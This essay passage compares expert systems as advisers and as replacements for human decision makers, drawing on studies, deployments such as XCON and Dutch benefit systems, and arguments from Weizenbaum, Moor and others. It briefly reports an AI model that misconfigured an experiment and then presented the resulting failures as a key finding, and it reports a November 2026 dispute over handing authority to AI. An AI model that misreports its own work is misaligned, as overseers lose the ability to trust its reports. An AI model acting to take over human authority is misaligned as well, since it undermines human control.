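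This is a stronger reply to the argument than MYCIN's scores. A sum of five numbers involves less understanding than any expert system, so if it can be more accurate than a specialist, line 1, read as a claim about accuracy, is false for that kind of decision. Such a result also favours replacement over advice, because an expert who is free to change the answers of a more accurate formula may make them worse.

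Evidence that statistical formulas decide well doesn't show that hand-written rules do as well. A statistician usually sets a formula's weights from the outcomes of past cases, then checks the formula on new ones. The bank's rules come from what lenders believe about their own work, and the bank might never check them against repayments. A formula also lets a strength make up for a weakness, so a spotless repayment record could outweigh debts at 31% of income, but under the bank's rules nothing can make up for being one percentage point over the 30% limit.

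Part of the reason formulas succeed also applies to expert systems. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), Dawes reviewed studies in which researchers fitted a formula to an expert's own past judgements without using any data on outcomes. The formula generally predicted better than the expert it imitated, apparently because it was more consistent. Expert systems are equally consistent. But the researchers worked out the weights from experts' actual judgements, whereas people who write expert systems rely largely on experts' accounts of how they decide, which the Dreyfuses gave reasons to distrust. Hand-written rules therefore need their own tests, such as the EXGAME experiment with a business game.

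Formulas also need many similar past cases with known outcomes. A bank has thousands of old loans to learn from, but a firm choosing where to build its second warehouse has nothing comparable. The evidence therefore supports replacing human decision makers mainly in routine operational decisions.

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick to the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data. The loan applicant who missed two payments while she was in hospital is another example of this brittleness.

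The objection is sound, but Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions to it. Suppose that a program gets 900 of 1,000 loan decisions right, and that 20 of its 100 mistakes involve true exceptions. A loan officer spots and corrects all 20. She also overrules the program in 60 other cases that seem exceptional to her, and is right in 15 of them and wrong in 45. She has corrected 35 mistakes and made 45 new ones, so the bank ends up with 890 right decisions, ten fewer than with the program alone. If all mistakes are equally serious, an officer improves on the program only when more than half of her interventions are right.

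That suggests people should be able to intervene only on facts that are certain, plainly relevant and too unusual for the program to cover. They could act on a hospital letter, for example, but not on a feeling that the applicant seemed evasive. Whether people keep to such limits depends on how humans and machines work together, which experimenters have studied as a separate question.

### What AI models of 2026 can do

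McCarthy and the Dreyfuses criticised programs built from hand-written rules. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can carry out long tasks with software tools. Line 2 fits them much less well. A current model given the teenager's loan application would very probably flag the twenty years in one job, even though nobody wrote a rule for that.

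Some scholars still hold that judgement can't be automated. In *Seven Elements of Phronesis*, Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues (2023) divide phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, into seven elements, including emotions, intuition and "not-knowing". They illustrate the last with an emergency nurse who stays alert to the chance that a routine case hides something serious. They argue that automated systems can't do this because such systems need known data and can't change their ultimate goals. The argument is conceptual, and they did not test it on any system. The point about goals also seems to rule out the nurse, since she wants the patient to get well throughout and only changes her mind about what is wrong.

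Tests on real work show a more ordinary weakness in judgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round of a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, and did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying, when a careful researcher would have suspected the set-up.

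Newer models followed within weeks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Hong and colleagues had pointed out after the first round that Epoch would reject or revise such work from an employee, so on this evidence a person still has to check the models' work.

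Epoch's tasks are mostly research and design. Several groups have tested business decisions more directly by letting models run simulated companies, often comparing them with a fixed program. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, June 2026) gave each model a software start-up with $1 million in cash to manage for 500 simulated days. Only three models finished above $1 million in any run, and every model did worse than a rule-based program. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models run an export shop that started with $80,000. Just over half of the runs lost money. The best model ended with $188,488 on average, while the best strategy designed by human experts reached $436,195.

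Critics of expert systems would have recognised one failure in the export shop. The model MiniMax M2.5 identified that delivery costs varied by country, but wrote itself a pricing program that charged the same price everywhere. In one run, 98 of its 142 orders went out below cost. Other models handled trouble much better. On day 19, GPT-5.5 had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock, so it stopped its own script, sold off the slow-moving goods and rewrote its prices.

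These results don't quite support hand-written rules. The strongest strategy for the export shop was far more elaborate than a list of if-then rules, since it kept revising statistical estimates of demand. Pan and colleagues also built both the simulated market and the strategies. Although the strategies used only information that the models could see, their designers knew what kinds of events could happen in the market. A simulation also leaves out events that its designers didn't include, such as someone going into hospital, so it suits fixed programs better than a real company would.

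Other results favour the models. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), published in September, put eight companies in competition. A fixed rule policy came fourth of nine, with an average loss of $47,300. GPT-6 Astra came first, with an average gain of about $117,000, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max also beat the rules. The researchers had chosen the policy by computer search through 75 simulated markets, so its result is weak evidence about rules taken from human experts. In *FM-Bench* (2026), every model completed 20 simulated years of managing a football club, while scripted policies failed in seven of nine runs. However, *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tested eleven models of an earlier generation on company finance, and only 16% of runs survived 132 simulated months.

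The premise that machines lack common sense was close to true of the expert systems Khalil wrote about. The only part of this objection that still applies to current models is that they are not yet dependable enough at open-ended work, and they are improving quickly. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best success rate on a set of real freelance projects rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Epoch has dropped one of its own tasks, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The group now partly automates that step in its daily work, while its staff still do the designs that require judgement.

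## Tests and uses of expert systems in the two roles

Yanqing Duan, then a doctoral student at Aston University in Birmingham, used a simulated company to compare the two roles of an expert system, decades before anyone put language models in charge of such companies. Duan built one program to run the company and another to advise people who were running it. Both programs dealt with the same job, whereas working systems differ in their tasks as well as their roles, so the comparison is much cleaner than any that working systems allow. However, the mistakes of working systems cost real money and affect real applicants.

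### EXGAME and ADGAME

Duan (1993), in *The use of expert systems for decision making in organizations*, chose a business game because it gave more control over the experiments than a real organisation would. In a business game, teams each manage an imaginary company and compete over several rounds. The Aston game simulated a manufacturing company, and students usually played it.

EXGAME, the program in the replacement role, managed a company with very little human input. Duan based its structure on Anthony's three levels of decision, ran it several times against human rivals, and judged it by its performance. ADGAME, the adviser, grew out of EXGAME and helped human players manage their companies. Duan measured how well its users did and analysed what they thought of it.

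Duan, Edwards and Robins (1998) reported in *Experiences with EXGAME* that the system outperformed human players at the operational level, but that replacing human input at the strategic level was impractical. In a game of this kind, operational decisions include how much material to order, and strategic decisions include whether to compete on price or quality.

The evidence on tactical decisions is harder to interpret. Edwards, Duan and Robins (2000) concluded in *An analysis of expert systems for business decision making at different levels* that replacement works for tactical decisions too. They based their conclusions on both EXGAME and a review of many years of commercial use, so this conclusion may rest more on the companies' experience than on the game.

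EXGAME's trouble with strategy may come partly from how the team built it. They had no real expert to interview, so they divided the knowledge base into modules and improved it by experimenting. Experimenting works well on rules for ordering material, because every round tests them again. It teaches the developers much less about a strategy, because a strategy may take a whole game to succeed or fail and the result also depends on what rivals do. The operational result shows that hand-written rules can beat student players. Because the team had no expert, the result doesn't show that an interviewer can extract good rules from one, which the Dreyfus brothers doubted.

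ADGAME could help players make better decisions only if they understood its advice and used it. The quality of the decisions therefore depended on the player as well as the program, so an organisation that buys an advisory system can't infer from the program's accuracy how good its own decisions will be.

Many users expected ADGAME to save them time, but it didn't. EXGAME did make decision making more efficient. The difference makes sense because consulting an adviser takes time. Suppose a manager needs 20 minutes to make a decision alone, and 8 minutes to enter the facts and read the program's advice. She saves time only if the advice cuts her own thinking to less than 12 minutes. But a person who thinks less about each case is also less likely to notice a bad recommendation.

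Duan also found that ADGAME had to differ from EXGAME in places and could not just be an extension of it. The bank's loan program illustrates a possible reason. If it decides alone, it needs an outcome for every applicant, including the one who missed two payments. If it advises a loan officer, it can stop at "ask her about the missed payments", but it may also need to show how close she came to the limits, or what would happen if the officer lent her less. So a bank that has used a program successfully as an adviser shouldn't assume that it can remove the officer and keep the same rules, because some of them may work only when the officer handles cases they don't cover.

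An earlier experiment was more favourable to advice on strategy. Barton, Rajkumar and Randolph (1990), in *Use and Effectiveness of an Analogy-Based Expert System*, gave players of another business game a system that quickly retrieved relevant past decisions and their results. The players' scores improved. They used the system most at the start and hardly at all near the end, so the researchers inferred that it helped more with early strategy than with later operations. The players might also have stopped using it because they had learned the game. Still, retrieving examples could plausibly help with strategy, since it doesn't require anyone to write down rules for choosing a strategy.

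### The game as evidence

Students are easier to beat at ordering materials than a production manager with twenty years in the job. The game also made things easier for EXGAME because its market followed fixed rules, so it could hardly test the system for brittleness. Edwards and colleagues themselves call the work a "pilot experiment".

These simplifications make replacement easier, so the failure at the strategic level is more informative than the success at the operational level. A program that can't set strategy in a simplified market is unlikely to do so in a real one. But the failure may reflect the limits of the rules one small team could write around 1990. The expert-designed strategy for the simulated export shop ran the whole company without a person, although it was much more than a fixed list of rules.

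The game can't test the ethical part of Khalil's argument. He worried about decisions that call for emotions and values, but the manufacturer in the game is imaginary, so nobody loses a home or a job when it cuts production. The Aston results are evidence only about whether the decisions were good for the company.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

Digital Equipment let its customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Each order needed a plan for fitting together about 90 components. Polit, a member of Digital's artificial intelligence group, explains in *R1 And Beyond* that employees called technical editors used to check orders for parts that would not work together and write the assembly instructions. They had become a bottleneck, and several attempts to automate their work with conventional programs had failed.

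John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built XCON, which he called R1, to do the editors' job. *The Formative Years*, McDermott's account of the project, says that Digital tested it in late 1979 on the 50 most recent orders. Six experts took eight hours to check the first plan, two hours for the second and about an hour for each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in finer details than human configurers worked out. The developers corrected the faults after each batch of ten orders, so the later batches tested a better program. The experts thought XCON was likely to do the job better than people, whose attention lapses.

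XCON went into regular use in January 1980, but Digital did not yet trust it to decide alone. The technical editor who had configured that model of computer became XCON's "supervisor" and checked its diagrams before passing them to the technicians who assembled the machines. The editor was about as well qualified a reviewer as an organisation could find. XCON was clearly an adviser by these standards, because the editor knew enough to disagree with the program, could read the original order, and could hold back a bad plan.

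The supervisors turned out to have plenty to do. Digital's managers had expected XCON to configure at least 90% of orders correctly soon after the test. But from May to December 1980, staff at the plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell about evenly into five groups:

- wrong descriptions of components
- wrong rules
- missing rules
- errors in the data that people had entered
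- false alarms, in which the person reporting the problem was confused

If each order had at most one report, XCON's rules and descriptions were at fault in about 24% of orders, people entered the wrong data in 8%, and the supervisors were mistaken in another 8%. About four in five reports therefore identified a real problem, far more than the half that a reviewer must get right to improve on a program.

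McDermott attributed the poor results to XCON having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. However carefully the experts examined fifty orders, they could not learn from them how the program would handle thousands of other combinations. This is a good practical reason to start an expert system as an adviser, even if the organisation intends to let it decide later.

Computer configuration is also unusually well suited to human review, because experts can usually agree on whether a plan has a fault, such as a cable that is too short. If the supervisor misses a fault, the technician may still find it when building the computer. A loan officer who wrongly refuses an applicant has no similar step that would reveal the mistake.

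One early complaint about XCON concerned incomplete orders. About 20% of orders lacked a part that the machine needed, and XCON added the part and planned the complete machine. In July 1980 a plant manager pointed out that this made the plan useless for assembly, because the plant built what it could from the parts ordered and asked the customer whether to add what was missing or ship the remaining parts as spares. XCON's plans were technically sound, but they assumed that the customer would want the missing parts added. McDermott was shocked by the complaint, since supplying missing parts had been one of the main reasons for building XCON. The developers changed XCON to configure such orders twice, the second time leaving out the components that depended on missing parts.

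XCON improved a great deal. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page from Middlesex University, by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. As a program improves, reviewers take longer to find each fault. If checking an order thoroughly takes an hour, as it did in the 1979 test, a reviewer would need about 20 hours to find one faulty order at 95% accuracy and about 50 hours at 98%. Whether the checking is worthwhile depends on how much a faulty order costs.

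The savings also depended on constant upkeep. XCON reduced the need for people to configure computers, but it required people who could correct its rules. Digital planned a group of 12 people to look after it, and the programmers among them needed about three months to become proficient in its language. The program had about 850 rules at the end of 1980. By November 1983 it had about 3,300, along with 5,500 component descriptions, according to KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, because one that nobody updates soon becomes obsolete.

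### Benefit claims in Australia and the Netherlands

The Australian Department of Veterans' Affairs used its Compensation Claims Processing System to guide officials through more than 2,000 pages of legislation and 9,700 rules. In *Automated assistance to administrative decision-making* (2007), John McMillan, then Commonwealth Ombudsman, cites the department's own estimate that 30% fewer officers were deciding 30% more claims than under the old manual process. By that estimate, each officer was deciding about 86% more claims.

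The department also estimated that the system had cut decision time by 60%. ADGAME saved its users no time, but they were playing a business game and had no law to search. The veterans' system searched 2,000 pages of law for the relevant provision, work that officials would otherwise have had to do. It also recorded and validated claims and notified claimants of the result, so some of the saving may have come from clerical work that it took over completely.

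None of these figures measures how many claims the officers decided correctly. The department reported that decisions had become more consistent, but they would also be consistent if all the officers followed the same wrong rule. McMillan praised the system but warned in the same speech that officers tend to believe whatever answer a computer gives them.

Two Dutch case studies examined whether decisions were correct. Marga Groothuis, a legal scholar at Leiden University, drew random samples of decisions on first applications for two benefits. She checked each decision and its file against a list of legal requirements for content, wording and procedure. Groothuis and Svensson (2000) published the first overview in *Expert system support and juridical quality*, and Groothuis (2006) gives the counts in *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands*.

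The first sample came from a housing benefit that the Dutch planning ministry administered with an expert system called IHS. The system processed 75% of applications without human involvement. An official supplied some of the data for the rest, but IHS composed every decision, and nobody read the letters before they went out. The second sample came from one municipality's decisions on general welfare payments. Its officials used MR-ABW, an expert system that prompted them for facts, showed its conclusion after each answer, and drafted a decision that they could change.

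| | Housing benefit (IHS) | General welfare (MR-ABW) |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the system | Mostly replacement | Advisory |
| Decisions examined | 200 | 30 |
| Errors of content | 0 | 8 |
| Errors of wording | 16 | 12 |
| Errors of procedure | 5 | 5 |

The replacement system has a much better record, but the two systems handled very different benefits. The rules for housing benefit were complicated but left no room for judgement, so a program could calculate the right amount from the facts in the file, whereas welfare law required officials to weigh circumstances. Some of the gap therefore reflects the law each system applied. The perfect score on content also comes from a sample of only 200 decisions, so the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or some 15,000 of the 1,031,000 decisions the ministry made that year.

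The welfare cases are a better test of the argument that a person supplies what the system lacks. Five of the eight errors of content concerned sanctions on welfare applicants or recipients. The law required officials to consider certain circumstances before imposing a sanction. MR-ABW drafted the sanction but did not help officials weigh these circumstances. In all five cases the officials skipped that step, and so did not use the discretion that advocates of the advisory role want to protect.

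Groothuis saw a risk that officials would rely too much on the system and neglect their own knowledge. The five cases are consistent with this. But she had no sample of decisions officials made without an expert system, and they might have skipped the same step when working from paper forms.

Groothuis also sorted the 25 welfare errors by how much help the system gave with the task. One occurred where the system gave full support, 16 where its support was incomplete and eight where it gave none. These numbers are harder to interpret without the number of tasks of each kind. Programmers may also have left the hardest tasks unsupported because they could not write rules for them. Still, incomplete support looks particularly risky, because people may see a finished draft and assume that nothing remains to be done.

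In the one error under full support, the municipality should have disregarded some of a parent's earnings because the parent had a child under five. The program had the correct rule, but the official had probably answered one of its questions wrongly. De Bruin, Prakken and Svensson (2003) identified five possible causes of wrong decisions that arise between the user and the program even when the program's knowledge is sound. An organisation that tests only the rules will miss these causes. They used the list to look for risks in another Dutch welfare office.

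The two roles also differ in how errors of wording can be corrected. In 16 of the 200 housing decisions, IHS gave inadequate reasons because a few of its standard paragraphs left out steps in the reasoning. If the sample was typical, more than 80,000 applicants received such a letter in a year. The ministry could have fixed most of these letters at once by rewriting the paragraphs. MR-ABW's drafts had the same fault in 11 of the 30 welfare decisions, and each time an official could have improved the text but didn't.

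### Why most early systems disappeared

XCON and IHS lasted for years, but they were not typical. In the early 1990s Grandon Gill, an American information systems researcher, collected information by telephone about a group of expert systems from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, found that by 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, and about a third were still thriving.

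Gill concluded that the main causes of these failures were managerial: users did not accept the system, its developers left, the organisation struggled to move from building it to maintaining it, or priorities changed. Most of the failures did not seem to result from bad advice or poor returns. Other surveys found some of the same problems. Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal (1995), in *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success*, advised companies to shape users' expectations and to understand how a system would change their jobs. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins's 1980s survey, *Expert systems in UK business*, found that companies that began with a large project seemed to run a greater risk of failure, mainly because of how people reacted to it.

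A system's role could affect its survival through the first of Gill's causes. An advisory system needs its users' cooperation in every case and can fall out of use if they ignore it, whereas managers can keep a replacement system running even if their staff dislike it. Tessec, an earlier Dutch expert system for welfare decisions, illustrates the problem for advisory systems. Svensson recounts that several studies in the 1980s found that it could improve decisions, but the municipalities did not adopt it and its development stopped.

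Yet MR-ABW did a similar job, also as an adviser, and about a fifth of Dutch municipalities were using it in daily work, so advisory use can't have been the whole reason Tessec failed. Gill's other causes of failure seem at least as dangerous to a system that replaces officials. If its developers leave and nobody updates its rules, no official is there to notice when an outdated rule is applied to an applicant, whereas an official advised by an outdated system can still check the law.

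The kind of task may explain how long an expert system lasts better than its role does. Coakes, Merchant and Lehaney (1997), in *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, surveyed British organisations and found very little use of expert systems. Those in use were often in routine roles. Routine work offers many similar cases, which help to pay for upkeep, and its rules are easier to write. It is also the work that organisations are most willing to hand over completely. Systems that replace people could therefore last longer on average than systems that advise them, even if removing the human decision maker did not itself make them last longer.

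Long use does not prove that a system decides well. When an organisation stops using an advisory system, its staff can carry on deciding cases as before. But a ministry that lets a program process 750,000 applications a year may no longer employ enough people who could do the work, and might have to keep the program even if its decisions were poor.

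## The arguments from values and from bias

On some views, a program could get every case right and people should still not let it decide. Khalil's second reason for using expert systems only as advisers, that they lack emotions and values, leaves room for such a view. It combines three claims:

- A decision maker must be able to feel.
- A decision maker must have values of its own.
- Some decisions belong to people, however well a machine would make them.

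A benefit claim helps to separate the two arguments. Suppose a country refuses unemployment benefit for 13 weeks to anyone who left their last job voluntarily, because parliament wanted to discourage people from giving up work they could have kept. A cook resigns because her restaurant has not paid her for six weeks. The expert system prompts her to say whether she resigned or was dismissed. She answers truthfully, and it refuses her claim. Parliament would have excused her if it had thought of her case.

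The example is close to one in *Computerized Administrative Decision Making and Fundamental Rights* (Fremont 1994). Fremont, a Canadian law professor, says that deciding whether a claimant left a job voluntarily calls for a closer look at the facts, though he thinks an expert system could in theory handle such questions.

### Feelings and values of one's own

An official who feels sorry for the cook is more likely to ask why she resigned. There is also some evidence that people decide badly without emotions. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient who felt very little after surgeons removed a brain tumour. He still did well on intelligence tests, but he could no longer hold a job and lost his savings in unwise ventures. This is evidence about human brains, but a program need not work like one, and the formulas that predicted better than clinicians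 had no feelings.

Sympathy can also distort a decision. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), Daniel Batson and colleagues told students about a fatally ill girl on a waiting list and let them move her ahead of children who needed help more or had waited longer. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt. A sympathetic official might likewise help the cook at the expense of a claimant the official never meets.

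The claim about values is stronger. In *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum distinguish judgement from reckoning. People exercising judgement work out which values matter as part of understanding the situation, whereas reckoning applies values that were fixed beforehand. They are writing about modern learning algorithms, but the description of reckoning fits hand-written rules at least as well. The 13-week rule fixes in advance how much weight to give to discouraging resignations, and the program cannot change that weight when the cook applies.

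Still, it doesn't follow that the decision maker needs values of its own. An official who believes that nobody should resign has such values, and would refuse the cook because of them. Fremont argues that claimants are entitled to an objective application of the law and to equal treatment, which partly means protection from officials' personal values. The cook needs a decision maker that can discover why she resigned and recognise that refusing her would not serve the rule's purpose. An expert system can do this only for exceptions that its authors wrote down, so the objection is again about brittleness.

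### Weizenbaum's limit

The claim that some decisions belong to people is harder to test, because it applies even if a machine performs well. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for it in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He was not opposed to automation, and had worked on a system that processed cheques for the Bank of America. But in the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. David Berry quotes him in *The Limits of Computation* expressing alarm at how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program.

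Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's builders, reviewed the book. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced it to a short argument:

1. It is wrong to cause anyone to receive treatment as less than a whole person.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever people can't put into language.
3. So it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

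Weizenbaum's own examples were the work of judges and psychiatrists. He granted that computers might sometimes reach "correct" decisions in such work, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". A program has never gone unpaid or worried about the rent, so even if it had a rule that excused the cook, it would apply the rule without understanding what she had been through. He had also warned in 1972 that if no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has any basis for challenging it.

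Buchanan replied that it is sometimes right to ignore most of what makes someone a particular person. Voting works that way, since every ballot is anonymous and counts the same. He also pointed out that anyone who pushes the argument far enough must prefer the worst human decision maker to the best possible program. He objected to Weizenbaum's suggestion that some moral refusals need no explanation, arguing that the public can't weigh a refusal without knowing the reasons for it.

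The philosopher Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that people are owed "recognition respect", the respect due to anyone simply as a moral agent. On this view, when a judge sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, that person deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it will mean for them. Something is lost if a machine decides instead, even if human experts agree that it was right. Susienka confines the argument to high-stakes decisions, especially within relationships such as that of doctor and patient, and wants public debate to settle which decisions qualify. She applies it mainly to generative and predictive AI, and much less to rule-based systems.

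If Susienka is right, an official who passes on the program's answer without making it her own has not borne the weight of the decision. The argument therefore counts almost as much against an advisory system whose users approve whatever it recommends as against a system that decides alone.

Respect of this kind can also do harm. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 20 of every 1,000 benefit claims and officials wrongly refuse 60. Giving all 1,000 claimants a human decision would then deny 40 more of them money they were owed, and it would be hard to persuade those 40 that they had gained in dignity. Requiring human decisions only in high-stakes cases doesn't solve the problem, because mistakes do the most harm in those cases. An office could reduce the harm by letting the program grant claims by itself and sending every proposed refusal to an official, who could ask the cook why she resigned.

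### Moor's reply

James Moor (1979), a philosopher at Dartmouth College, answered Weizenbaum in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, accusing him of confusing a lack of information with a lack of competence. A foreign doctor may know little about a community's way of life and still treat its sick better than anyone born there. Similarly, a computer that never gets an infection might be very good at deciding how to treat one.

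Moor argued that we need evidence to judge how well a computer makes some kind of decision, and that the kind of evidence depends on how clear the standards are. Betting on horses has clear standards, because a horse wins or it doesn't, so a long record of winners is enough and the gambler's reasons hardly matter. Grading has fuzzy standards. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were "correct", so a critic has to look at the reasons for each. Moor thought that critics could judge computers this way too, and cited MYCIN, which could show a doctor the reasons for its conclusions.

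He then rejected three rules that sound sensible:

| Proposed rule | Moor's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Computers should never make decisions that people want to make | People might want to make medical decisions that a computer could make far better, saving lives |
| Computers should never make decisions that people make more competently | Some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of competence |
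| Computers should never make decisions that people can't override | If computers drove cars more safely, and accidents soared whenever people took over, it could be better to prevent them from taking over |

His example of the cars directly challenges the advisory role, since people can overrule an adviser. But Moor did set one limit, which was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or which of them come first. People judge every other decision by these goals, and have nothing more basic by which to judge a change to the goals themselves. He didn't think this limit ruled out much, because people rarely change their basic goals.

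On Moor's position, managers must also ask what exactly the computer is competent to do, how its competence has been shown, and why using it serves people's goals better than using a person. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer had only listed the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. Someone else had decided to cut 20% and to do it by seniority.

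Moor's approach would not have let the benefit program decide the cook's case. The standards for a good reason to resign are fuzzy, so a tester would give the program a varied set of resignations and examine the reasons for its decisions. "She resigned" is a poor reason for refusing someone whose employer had stopped paying her, and the test would reveal this. The office could then add an exception for unpaid wages and test the program again. Weizenbaum's objection would still apply after this change, but his rule guarantees only that a human decides the cook's case, and that person might also overlook her unpaid wages.

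Officials make mistakes. Fremont cites a Canadian commission of inquiry that put mistaken unemployment insurance payments in 1986 at $120 million. The commission attributed 15% of this, or $18 million, to wrong decisions by officials and another 20% to clerical errors. He suspects the true figure would be much higher from the claimants' point of view.

In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025), Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argues that Moor's limit can't keep computers away from values, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. The repaired benefit rule illustrates her point. Six weeks without pay seems a good reason to resign, but one late payment may not be, and a program needs a cutoff somewhere between them. Choosing any cutoff means weighing how much to protect workers against how much to discourage resignations. Moor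 could reply that people make this choice when they adopt the rule, but they make it only for the cases they foresaw.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued about a similar question, but for superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people and very different from a list of rules. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios on a view common inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. People familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions said some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. Supporters argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. Like Moor, they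 use the example of cars that drive more safely than people.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

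Executives at Anthropic's rivals had defended human control without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

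Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He thought the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposed the first but thought the second clearly desirable in many cases, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, for example to limit job losses.

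Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

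The two sides' stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. All these companies sell products that automate work, and all their leaders say that people should stay in control. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is also close to Moor's, but a benefit office is hard to place on either side of it. A program that handles the cook's claim from beginning to end has completed a task. If it handles every claim in the country, however, the way it treats unpaid workers who resign is in effect national policy, whether or not parliament intended it.

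### How bias gets into a system

Khalil's third reason was that expert systems may contain intentional or accidental bias. A system is biased in this sense if it consistently treats some group worse for reasons unrelated to the decision's purpose. Khalil thought an expert system depends on its information, inferential rules and decision criteria, and bias can enter through any of these.

Organisations can have worse information about some people than about others. A bank clerk can confirm with one telephone call that an office worker has held her job for four years. A cleaner whom one family has paid in cash for four years has no personnel department, so the clerk may enter her job history with a certainty of only 0.7. If the rule for low risk has a strength of 0.8 and every other condition is certain, the finding of low risk has a certainty of 0.8 for the office worker and 0.56 for the cleaner.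 A bank that requires 0.6 would refuse the cleaner, although nothing suggests that she is less likely to repay.

A rule can be biased even if it never mentions a group. The bank's requirement of two years in the same job works against seasonal workers and against people who have recently returned from raising children, most of whom are women. Whoever wrote the rule may not have had any of these people in mind, but someone who wanted to exclude them could have written the same rule, so reading it would not reveal whether the bias was intended.

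Decision criteria include the cutoffs and what counts as success. Susienka gives the example of a lender that cares more about avoiding bad loans than about judging every applicant accurately, and so turns away some people who would have repaid. She also discusses COMPAS, a statistical program that American courts have used to predict whether offenders will commit another crime. It more often wrongly rated black people as high risk and white people as low risk. Its owner rejects many of the criticisms, and Susienka notes that much of the dispute seems to depend on the definition of fairness.

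Two reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose that 100 people from each of two towns apply for loans, and that 40 from the first town and 20 from the second would default. The program refuses 40 people from the first town, 30 of them correctly, and 20 from the second, 15 of them correctly. Its refusals are equally accurate in both towns, because three-quarters of the people refused in each would have defaulted. But it has refused 10 of the 60 applicants from the first town who would have repaid, or 17%, and only 5 of the 80 from the second, or 6%.

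Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that better design can't remove this conflict. If two groups default at different rates, no imperfect method of prediction can make its refusals equally reliable for both and also give both the same rates of each kind of error. A human lender of the same accuracy faces the same limit, so the result doesn't favour either role. It means that somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, and Moor would presumably leave that choice to people.

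### The admissions program at St George's

St George's Hospital Medical School in London had roughly 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places. It interviewed about a quarter of them and offered places to about 70% of those. In the 1970s Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to choose whom to interview, hoping to save work and make the choices more consistent. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), he analysed how the staff chose candidates, then adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the computer was doing all the initial selection.

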